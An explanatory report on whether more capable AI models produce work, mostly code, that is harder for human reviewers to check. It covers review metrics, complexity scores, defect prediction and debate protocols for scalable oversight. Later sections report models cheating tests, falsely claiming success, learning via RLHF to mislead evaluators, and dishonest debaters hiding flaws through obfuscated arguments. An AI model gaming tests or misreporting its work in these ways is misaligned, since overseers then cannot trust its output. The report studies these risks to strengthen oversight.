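# Do more capable AI models produce work that is harder for people to check?

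## The question and how it can be measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a growing share of the world's software and some of its mathematics. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. People are still largely responsible for checking this work.

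In a typical case, a programmer asks a model to fix a fault in an online shop's payment code. The model changes 300 lines across six files and describes the change, and a colleague has to decide whether it is right. A year later, a better model does the same job. It makes fewer mistakes, but its code may be longer or more intricate, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The programmer may also trust it more and ask for a whole new payment system instead of a repair. The question is whether the colleague's job has become harder.

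The question is whether, as AI models become more capable, their work becomes larger, more complex or more convincing faster than people get better at finding errors in it. Capability means how hard a task a model can complete correctly, and researchers measure it by benchmark scores or by model generation. The finished work, called the artifact, may be a code change or a proof. Most of the evidence concerns code.

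### Reviews and what they miss

Google's handbook on software engineering defines code review as someone other than the author reading code, often before it enters the team's shared codebase. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, each review covers a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge changes into a project, that is, to accept them into the shared code. The reviewer sees a description, the discussion so far, the results of automated tests and the "diff", which shows the lines added and removed. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three options for the reviewer: comment without a verdict, approve, or request changes. Because an approval needs no written comment, researchers distinguish substantive reviews, which include at least one, from silent approvals, which don't show how closely anyone read the code.

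To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a pull request of 2,000 lines contains ten defects. The reviewer reports nine problems, of which six are real and three are false alarms. Recall, the share of defects the reviewer found, is six out of ten, and the miss rate, the share not found, is four out of ten. Precision, the share of reports that are right, is six out of nine. If the author fixes the six real defects and the reviewer then approves the pull request, the other four enter the shared code as escaped defects. Defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines, falls from five to two.

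Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many defects there are to find. Software testers therefore use the "defect detection percentage", which ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines as the defects found at one stage of testing divided by those found at that stage or by any means afterwards. Defects that nobody ever finds are left out, so the measure overstates the share that the checker caught. The result also depends on which defects are counted. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from real pull requests. The top five findings from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had identified before merging but only 64.2% of those that came to light afterwards, which gives miss rates of about 20% and 36%.

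False alarms matter because any checker can lower its miss rate by reporting more. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the automated reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own pull requests, and give the expected value of a reported finding as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

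The middle term can be large. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same system, Trębacz recalled writing code and thinking some of the tool's comments on it were wrong, then realizing only after an hour of close study that they were right.

### Scoring a function by hand

Comparisons of AI models often use code complexity as a stand-in for how hard the code is to check, because a program can score complexity from the code alone, whereas measuring a miss rate requires reviewers and a list of defects. Two complexity scores are common.

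Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. The shortcut in SciTools' *McCabe* for calculating it is to count the decision points and add one. The Python function below decides whether a bank customer may withdraw money.

```python
def can_withdraw(account, amount):
    if account.frozen:
        return False
    if amount > account.balance:
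        return False
    if amount > account.daily_limit:
        return False
    return True
```

There are three decisions, so the score is 4. The formal definition in *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996) gives the same answer. In this definition, the function is a graph with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move between steps. The complexity is e − n + 2, where e is the number of arrows and n the number of nodes. This function has ten arrows and eight nodes (three decisions, four return statements and the exit), so its complexity is 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. The score is also the number of test cases that Watson and McCabe's method requires. Here, the four cases could be a frozen account, a balance that is too low, an amount over the limit, and a withdrawal that goes through.

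Cognitive complexity is a later score, meant to track how hard code is to read. Ann Campbell devised it at Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis tools. Under the rules in *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021), each `if`, loop or similar break in the top-to-bottom flow adds one point, plus one more for every level of nesting around it. Returning early from a function adds no points. The three tests above are not nested, so they score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

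Now put the same three tests inside one another:

```python
def can_withdraw(account, amount):
    if not account.frozen:                      # +1
        if amount <= account.balance:           # +2
            if amount <= account.daily_limit:   # +3
                return True
    return False
```

This version gives the same answer as the flat version for every input. It still has three decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity remains 4 (the graph now has eight arrows and six nodes), but its cognitive complexity has doubled to 6. The extra points represent the burden of keeping all three conditions in mind to understand the innermost line, whereas in the flat version the reader can forget each condition after passing it.

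Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* compares two functions that each have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The first adds up prime numbers, using an `if` inside a loop inside another loop, and has a cognitive complexity of 7. The second turns a number into a word by looking it up in a short list of cases, and has a cognitive complexity of 1. Campbell also quotes McCabe's 1976 paper, in which McCabe had already conceded that a cyclomatic complexity limit of ten per function seemed unreasonable for long lists of cases.

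Neither score measures whether code is correct. If the second test in the flat version used `>=` instead of `>`, the bank would refuse any customer who tried to empty an account, but this defect would not change either score. Whether code with higher scores tends to have more defects is a separate empirical question. Campbell based the weights on programmers' intuitions about effort, not on how long people took to read code.

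### Per line, per task and in use

The nested function is also shorter, with six lines instead of eight, so its cyclomatic complexity per line is a third higher even though both functions have the same number of decisions. Dividing by length can create or hide a difference between two pieces of code. This matters a good deal when comparing AI models, because they differ in how much they write.

Difficulty per line measures how hard a passage of fixed length is for a reader. Sonar publishes a leaderboard that gives every model the same pool of programming tasks and uses an automated analyser to count complexity per thousand lines and bugs per million lines. A bug here is a warning from the analyser, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. A model can improve its position by writing better code or by padding the same logic with simple lines.

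Measuring difficulty per task means comparing everything each model writes for the same assignment. Sonar has also reported such totals, including the number of lines each model wrote for the same 4,442 tasks. This measure is closer to a reviewer's experience, because reviewers approve a pull request as a whole. However, it assumes that people give new models the same tasks they gave older ones.

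Difficulty in use is the load on reviewers when more capable models are given larger tasks and produce more work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Much of the recent work comes from coding agents, systems that read a codebase, edit files and run tools to finish a task, sometimes without supervision. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Reviewers still have to read the additional code, whatever its quality.

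The three comparisons can give conflicting results. In the invented example below, a team replaces an older model with a newer one whose code is simpler per line. The scores measure cognitive complexity.

| Comparison | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per thousand lines | 200 | 150 | down by a quarter |
| Same task | 100 lines, score 20 | 160 lines, score 24 | up by a fifth |
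| A week of review in use | 10 changes of 100 lines, total score 200 | 30 changes of 500 lines, total score 2,250 | up elevenfold |

A new model could write cleaner code and still leave a team's reviewers with more work than they can handle. The opposite could also happen. If a model wrote dense but very short solutions and the team kept its tasks small, each line would be harder to check, but the weekly reviewing load would fall.

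### What depends on the answer

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that keep human supervision reliable when AI does work that people cannot fully check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The remedy depends on whether reviewers lack time or ability. If there are more changes to review but each is as easy to judge as before, a company can hire reviewers, inspect a sample or slow down. If a single change of ordinary size has become harder to judge, ten more reviewers may all miss the same defect, and people need other help, such as the debates between models and the self-critique that *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists among the proposed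 methods. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm oversight long before AI output goes beyond expert understanding. Difficulty in checking also matters for training, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer, and an error that raters cannot see may earn as much reward as correct work.

### An ideal study

An experiment could answer the question by keeping the reviewers the same and varying the model. Several generations of models would attempt every task in a fixed set. Experienced programmers who knew the codebase would each review changes from all the generations, in random order and without labels, and no reviewer would see the same task twice. Some of the changes would be correct, so that the researchers could count false alarms as well as misses. They would also record how long each review took and how sure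 the reviewer was, because if work became more convincing without becoming more correct, reviewers should confidently approve defective changes. This part of the experiment would measure how hard the work is to check per task and, after dividing by the length of the change, per line. A second part would measure difficulty in use by giving each generation tasks of the size that programmers really hand to it.

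The researchers would also need to know every defect in advance, which is the hardest condition to meet. They could plant the defects, which ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2021) calls fault seeding, but planted defects may not resemble a strong model's own errors. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of 917 students working with AI-generated code, the injected bugs were typically small, local edits to a correct program. A strong model might instead misread a requirement and carry the mistake consistently through six files. Alternatively, the researchers could collect errors that models really made, identifying them through heavy testing, expert audit and months of use. Even then, the list may leave out the most important defects. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that one of their test sets contained only issues that people had already identified,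 so they could not use it to tell whether any new issue the automated reviewer reported was correct.

Better models also require larger experiments. If an old model gets 40% of tasks wrong and a new one 4%, collecting 200 defective changes takes 500 tasks for the old model and 5,000 for the new. The new model will tend to fail on harder tasks, so if reviewers miss a higher share of its errors, the difference might be due to the tasks rather than the model. Comparing only tasks that both models get wrong removes most of that problem but leaves a small and unusually difficult sample. A careful study would report the miss rate on those shared failures alongside the number of defects reviewers missed across all tasks, since reviewers could miss a larger share of a better model's errors and still let fewer through.

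## What theory predicts

The miss rate is only one of four quantities that determine how many defects escape:

escaped defects = changes × lines per change × defects per line × miss rate

The formula is true by definition. The disagreement is about how each quantity changes as models improve.

In a hypothetical example, an older model writes a 200-line change with 10 defects per 1,000 lines, or two defects in total. A reviewer who misses 40% of them lets 0.8 through on average. A newer model does the same job in 400 lines with 5 defects per 1,000, so its change also contains two defects. These are harder to spot, and the reviewer misses 50% of them. An average of 1.0 defects now gets through, which is 25% more than before even though the defect density has halved.

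The break-even miss rate, m, is the one at which the new total equals the old:

400 × 0.005 × m = 0.8, so m = 0.8 ÷ 2 = 40%

The team gains from the new model only if the reviewer misses less than 40% of its defects. This break-even rate is the same as the old miss rate because the extra length cancels out the lower defect density. If the new model had kept to 200 lines, its change would have contained one defect and the break-even rate would have been 80%. If the team instead accepted three 400-line changes for every change it used to accept, the reviewer would have six defects to catch and the break-even rate would fall to 13%.

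The kinds of evidence in the following sections measure different terms:

| Term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of changes | Company records, developer surveys, public repositories |
| Lines per change | The same sources for code in use; comparisons of models on the same tasks for a fixed assignment |
| Defects per line | Comparisons of models on the same tasks; defect prediction, which tests whether size and complexity show where defects are |
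| Miss rate | Studies of human code review, experiments in which people check AI output, tests of AI reviewers; machine-checked proofs, which aim to bring the rate for errors of reasoning close to zero |
| Escaped defects | Later fixes in company records and public repositories, which reveal part of the total |

In practice, the terms affect one another. Reviewers may have less time for each line of a longer change, and they may look less carefully if they rarely encounter errors. The formula also gives a misspelt error message the same weight as a bug that charges a customer twice.

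### Finding an answer and confirming it

The main theoretical reason for optimism is that confirming an answer often takes less work than finding it. For example, a person trying to write 8,051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers could divide it by each prime in order, which would take 22 failed divisions before reaching 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can be hopeless while the multiplication remains easy. The work of checking depends on the length of the answer and not on the ability of whoever found it, so a much better solver doesn't make the checker's job harder.

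AI recently solved a famous problem of this kind. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939, concerns polynomial functions that move points around in space. According to the conjecture, if such a function's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can move every point back. A single function disproves this if it has a constant, non-zero determinant but sends two different points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found one in three dimensions using the company's model Claude Fable 5. It fit in a single social media post (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*), and other mathematicians could easily verify it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used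 the proof-checking program Isabelle to confirm that the determinant is always −2 and that three different points land on the same spot. Earlier mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, had published claimed proofs of the conjecture that contained subtle errors, so the form of the answer mattered more for checking than the ability of its author.

Code that passes its tests is only partly like this. An input that makes a program fail is easy to check, because anyone can run the program on it. But a correct program has to work on every possible input, and each test covers only one. In the earlier bank example, the version with `>=` in place of `>` would pass all four test cases if the approved withdrawal left some money in the account. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all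 at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years.

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Once someone has written a test suite with ample coverage, people can quickly check any number of proposed solutions. But if a model misreads the requirement and also writes the tests, the tests may contain the same misreading. The essay acknowledges that some programs take as long to follow as to write, and that an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. It is less convincing when it says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, because a layperson can see whether photos load but not whether strangers can read private messages.

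Trębacz and colleagues argue that in code review, writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while refuting a wrong one usually takes only a few targeted checks. This helps most when the reviewer has some idea where to look. An AI that solves a search problem can present its solution as proof, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people will probably lie less in computation than in facts it has learned and they haven't. If a model has learned from thousands of outages that a certain database setting fails under heavy load, there may be no short calculation that would confirm its advice, even if the advice is right.

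### Which errors survive

More capable models make fewer errors per line. They can also write tests, explain their choices, split a large change into small ones and produce a simpler version on request. All of this should help reviewers. However, the errors that remain may not be a random sample of those an older model would make.

Suppose an older model leaves ten defects in a piece of work, and the reviewer would catch six. A newer model checks its work before submitting it and removes five of the six that the reviewer would catch, but none of the other four. Five defects remain, and the reviewer finds one. The miss rate has doubled from 40% to 80%, yet four defects escape in both cases. Removing the obvious errors makes review look much less effective without making the final product any worse. More defects escape only if something else changes: the amount of code, the difficulty of the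 tasks, how careful the reviewer is, or how often the model makes errors that reviewers can't see.

Software testers knew about this kind of selection long before language models. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) called it the "pesticide paradox" and wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler ones that the method cannot catch.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect using AI models. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. For a fair comparison, the researchers measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B.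 Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

The formula's miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. With that checker, fewer wrong solutions would get through from the stronger author only if it produced less than 39% as many of them as the weaker author (0.32 ÷ 0.83). In another of the experiments, GPT-4o filtered the answers of two models from the same family. The larger model's success rate was 10.3 percentage points higher before filtering and 2.5 points higher among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, so filtering helped the smaller model more.

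These checkers were AI models, most of them small by current standards, and people may respond differently. The pattern also extends to stronger models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at identifying errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two.

A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy. If one model misjudges 10% of a set of true-or-false claims and another misjudges 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of the claims when their errors are independent, and on 5%, the maximum, when the first model also makes every error the second makes. *Decomposing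 and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses the same bounds to describe how often an AI overseer will agree with a wrong answer.

Training can create new errors that evaluators can't see, as well as filter out obvious ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: one for being correct, which is what developers want; the approval of a human evaluator with limited time; and an automatic score that imitates human approval, which is what training raises. An honest admission of failure may earn less of the second and third rewards than a wrong answer that looks right. In the paper's experiments, some programs written by the trained models were wrong but passed every test the evaluators had designed.

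Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. They expect the systems' errors to be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. They also expect some errors that reviewers would not think to look for, because no person would make them. For example, an AI might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would tip off the model under test. Their argument is strongest for "fuzzy" tasks, such as judging what an experiment implies, which have no clear test of success. They class writing the code for an experiment as "crisp", meaning that people can verify whether it succeeded, but they note that it involves many small judgement calls. They also acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

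Checking may also get harder because people give better models harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues report that models behave worse as tasks get harder. When a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples. These figures don't measure how often reviewers miss the misbehavior. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and checkers' ability to reject wrong solutions, but harder problems made checkers reject more correct ones. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake. If people check the same way, harder tasks may slow them down and cause more false alarms before they cause more missed defects.

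### Flaws that neither side can locate

If reviewers can't find a strong model's errors, perhaps another strong model can point them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue for opposing answers in short statements while a human judges which was more truthful and useful. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large pull request. One AI writes the code, and a second, the critic, claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a single call to a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is running and doesn't need to understand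 the rest of the pull request.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if an efficient debate can settle a question, the judge can decide it by reading very little of the transcript. The number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of bits. But the original theory of debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a flaw if there is one.

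Real debaters may face the obfuscated arguments problem, in which they know that an argument contains a false claim but can't find it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime and splits the claim into three: it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. (Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90.) The opponent can find 83 and refute the third claim. But if the number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, a quick test shows only that it isn't prime. Both debaters then know that one of the claims is false, but to identify it the opponent would have to narrow down where a factor lies, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If the dishonest debater splits the range into ten parts, and splits the part the opponent picks into ten again in each of two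 more rounds, an opponent who guesses every time has a one in a thousand chance of ending up at the false claim.

An obfuscated argument looks to the judge much like a long honest one, since almost every step that anyone inspects is correct. Making both debaters more capable may not help, because the dishonest one can choose a larger number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also arose naturally in experiments Barnes reported in 2020. A program is easier to investigate than a number, since a reviewer can run it and look at intermediate results, but a large change to a program can still contain a fault that shows up in the output long before anyone finds its cause.

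### What later debate protocols repair

A 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen and others avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a pull request, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would use up most of the time debate was supposed to save.

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, the prover still splits a claim into subclaims, but the critic, called the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong to debate next. Suppose that one subclaim in ten is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and if the same thing happens in the next round, the error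 shrinks to about one point. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

But an honest prover can lose too. If a true conclusion depends delicately on many uncertain subclaims, the estimator can win by giving them all low probabilities. The protocol therefore accepts only stable arguments, those whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. It also protects against false arguments only on average over many questions. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability wrongly.

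*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one for each question, and makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In its example, a claim is true if most published papers support it, and a debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the debater must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so an opponent who checks one of the papers cited as support at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie (1/6 ÷ 2/3). If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new protocol lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is this sensitive to a false report.

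The savings grow with the depth of the argument. If a claim rests on three levels of subclaims, with 99 under each claim, a full check would cover 970,299 final subclaims. With the same one in four chance at each level, a single run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one, and 191 runs would catch the lie with 95% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judges only by asking them for verdicts can do fundamentally better.

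Code often lacks the required stability. If one of a program's 99 functions is wrong, the claim that all of them are correct is false, but checking one function at random has only a 1 in 99 chance of finding the fault. Sampling therefore saves no work over reading every function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one. That works only if the tests fail for different reasons. A hundred tests that rest on the same misreading of the requirement provide little more evidence than one, and Bowkis and colleagues object that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine evidence that shares an assumption.

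## Defect prediction: does complexity show where the bugs are?

If complex code contains more bugs, a model that writes more complex code gives reviewers more to find. Defect prediction researchers test this kind of link by using a project's history to find which features of files or changes correlate with later bugs. Companies use the resulting models to decide what people should check most carefully. Most of the evidence comes from code that people wrote.

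### Building a predictor

Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, built a predictor for individual changes. They used more than 250,000 changes from eleven projects, including Mozilla, Eclipse and PostgreSQL. After labelling each change according to whether it had introduced a defect, they calculated 14 features in five groups:

- size, such as the number of lines added and deleted
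- spread, such as the number of files involved and how evenly the edits fall across them
- purpose, meaning whether the change repairs an earlier defect
- history, such as how many developers had worked on the files and how recently
- experience, meaning how many changes the author had made before.

Most of these are simple counts. The evenness measure is the entropy −Σ p log₂ p divided by its maximum possible value, where p is each file's share of the edited lines. A change to 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46 out of a possible 1.58, so its evenness is 0.92. None of the 14 features is a complexity score. Kamei and colleagues cite earlier research in which a file's history predicted defects better than its cyclomatic complexity did.

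They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and flagged every change with a probability above 0.5. They trained the model on nine tenths of the changes and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been tested. This is easier than predicting which future changes will introduce bugs, because the training data can include changes made after the ones in the test. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites later research showing that the features of bug-introducing changes shift over time, so a model trained on old changes gets worse.

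### Tracing a bug to its origin

The labels usually come from SZZ, a method that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. Suppose that in January a programmer writes the faulty `>=` test from the earlier bank example. In March a customer complains, and a colleague corrects the line and adds the note "Fix bug 234" to the change. SZZ searches such notes for words like "fix" and "bug", then looks up bug 234 in the team's bug reports to confirm that the change was a repair. It traces the lines that the repair altered back to the previous change to them, which here is the January one, and labels that change as defect-introducing.

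If someone had re-indented the line in February, the simplest version of SZZ would label the February change instead. Later versions ignore formatting, comments and blank lines, and some also ignore refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, according to *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026). Other errors are harder to remove. If the programmer had forgotten the balance check altogether, the repair would only add lines, leaving no old line to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, points out that the method also fails when the mistake and the repair are in different files. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) found low precision when a repair consisted of several changes, probably because some of them were unrelated to the bug.

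The accuracy of the labels is also hard to judge. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) notes that researchers have mostly checked small samples themselves, without having written the code. Some mislabelling may make large changes look riskier than they are, because if a bug fix also edits an unrelated line, that line is more likely to have come from a large change than a small one.

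SZZ can't label a change as bug-introducing until someone has found and fixed the bug, so the newest changes tend to appear to have the fewest bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that better models may be one reason for a decline in bug-introducing pull requests, but people have also had less time to find bugs in recent pull requests. Where a project reviews changes before merging, the labels cover only the bugs that reviewers missed. If large changes get more labels, developers may have made more mistakes in them, or reviewers may have caught fewer of those mistakes.

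### Complexity or length?

Complex code is usually long, and long code has more room for bugs, so a complexity score could be correlated with bugs even if complexity itself had no effect. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) uses invented figures to show how this can happen with another score, coupling. Coupling counts the other classes that a class is connected to, where a class is a bundle of data and the functions that work on it.

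| Classes | Faulty | Not faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high score | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Large, low score | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Small, high score | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Small, low score | 9 | 90 | 9% |
| All, high score | 91 | 19 | 83% |
| All, low score | 19 | 91 | 17% |

Across all 220 classes, the odds of a fault are 22.9 times as high for classes with a high score. Among classes of similar size, the score makes no difference. It seems to predict faults only because most of the high-scoring classes are large.

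El Emam and colleagues found much the same pattern in 174 classes of a telecommunications framework, 70 of which contained faults that had caused failures in use. For each class, they added up the cyclomatic complexity of its functions. An increase of one standard deviation in this total was associated with 1.74 times the odds of a fault. When they added class length to the model, the figure fell to 0.80, which was not significantly different from 1 (no effect). An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 2.37 times the odds. None of the metrics they studied remained significant after they controlled for length.

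This doesn't prove that complexity is harmless. The complexity totals and the lengths had a rank correlation of 0.88, so the framework contained few long, simple classes or short, complex ones to separate the two effects. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder must causally precede the variable it confounds, and that size does not. If a complex design requires more code, and the extra code contains bugs, controlling for length hides some of the design's harm. *Does class size matter?* (2021) found that the direct and indirect effects of size were significant for some metrics and systems but not others.

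Complexity scores can still be useful as warnings, whatever the cause. *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) found that they correlated with failures after release in five Microsoft systems, although no single set of scores predicted best in all five. But many scores add little to a line count. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) tested 52 metrics on applications that call language models, and 42 gave no useful signal beyond code size. Eight of the other ten counted distinct elements of a program rather than measuring its volume. Comparisons of AI-written code, covered later, also suggest that complexity adds little once length is known.

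### Code that keeps changing

A class of 1,000 lines is more likely to contain a fault than one of 100 lines, even if both have the same defect density. El Emam's result therefore doesn't show that long code is worse per line. Nagappan and Ball (2005), in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, predicted density directly. They studied 2,465 compiled components of Windows Server 2003, about 45 million lines, and the changes made for its first service pack.

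Raw counts, such as total lines, lines changed and number of edits, explained 5% of the variation in defects per thousand lines. Eight ratios of relative churn, such as the share of a component's lines that had changed, explained 81%. When Nagappan and Ball fitted a model to two thirds of the components, its predictions for the remaining third had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the actual defect densities.

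Part of the improvement may be due to arithmetic. If two components of 1,000 and 10,000 lines each have 100 changed lines and two defects, the shorter one has ten times the relative churn (10% against 1%) and ten times the defect density (2 per thousand lines against 0.2), just because both measures divide by length. However, the share of a component's files that had changed, which does not divide by lines, also had a rank correlation of 0.87 with defect density. If the link between relative churn and defects holds for AI-written code, an agent that rewrites half a component to fix a small fault may create a risk that a complexity score wouldn't show.

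### How much reading a predictor saves

Kamei and colleagues' model found 64% of the changes that introduced defects, and 34% of its warnings were correct. In the open-source projects, developers made an average of 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced defects. The model flagged 3.4 changes a day, including 1.3 of the defective ones. A team that read only the flagged changes would skip almost two thirds of all changes and miss about a third of the defective ones, even if its reviewers caught every bug in the changes they read.

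But the flagged changes may be long. Kamei and colleagues also limited the reviewers to 20% of all modified lines. Reviewers who started with the riskiest change and worked down the list covered only 5% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, compared with 20% if they had picked changes at random.

Ranking changes by risk per line worked better. For example, a 1,000-line change with a 90% chance of introducing a defect takes as much reading as ten 100-line changes with a 20% chance each, but the small changes should include two defective ones on average. With this ranking, the same budget covered 28% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, an average of 35%. The method favours small changes partly because it counts a change with five bugs the same as a change with one. It also assumes reading time is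 proportional to length.

Elaborate models aren't always needed to predict defects. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) includes LApredict, a logistic regression that relies on the number of added lines, among three widely recognized techniques.

### What slows readers down

A complexity score could fail to predict bugs and still show which code is hard to read. El Emam and colleagues describe the usual theory that a program's structure increases the mental burden on the people working on it, which leads them to make mistakes. They also review experiments that varied structure and measured how well people understood a program or how long they took to change it.

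The results were mixed. In one experiment, students took longer to change object-oriented programs than equivalent programs with other structures, and the effect was weaker among professionals. In another, novices understood small C++ programs better than equivalent Pascal ones, but when the programs were larger, those reading C++ did little better than guessing on questions about them.

Several experiments tested inheritance, which lets one class reuse another's functions, so a reader may have to look through several classes to understand one. Daly and colleagues found that people modified a program with three levels of inheritance faster than a flat one. With five levels, they were slower than with the flat program, but not significantly. Other researchers repeated part of this work in Java and mostly found that inheritance slowed people down. The time people needed correlated strongly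 with the number of functions they had to trace, and the researchers concluded that this number, rather than depth itself, explained the difference.

Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity do not capture this kind of tracing when they score one function at a time. Suppose a programmer moves each of the three tests in the bank function into a separate file and joins the results with `and`. Every function now scores lower than the original on both measures, but the reader has to open four files. Splitting code this way may make a change look simpler but slower to check. These experiments measured how well people understood code and how much effort they needed to modify it, and none tested how many defects a reviewer would find.

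### Meta's automatic approvals

Meta now uses a defect predictor to help decide which code changes people read at all. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in significant lines. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and coding agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. If both averages cover the same changes, the average developer now produces about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

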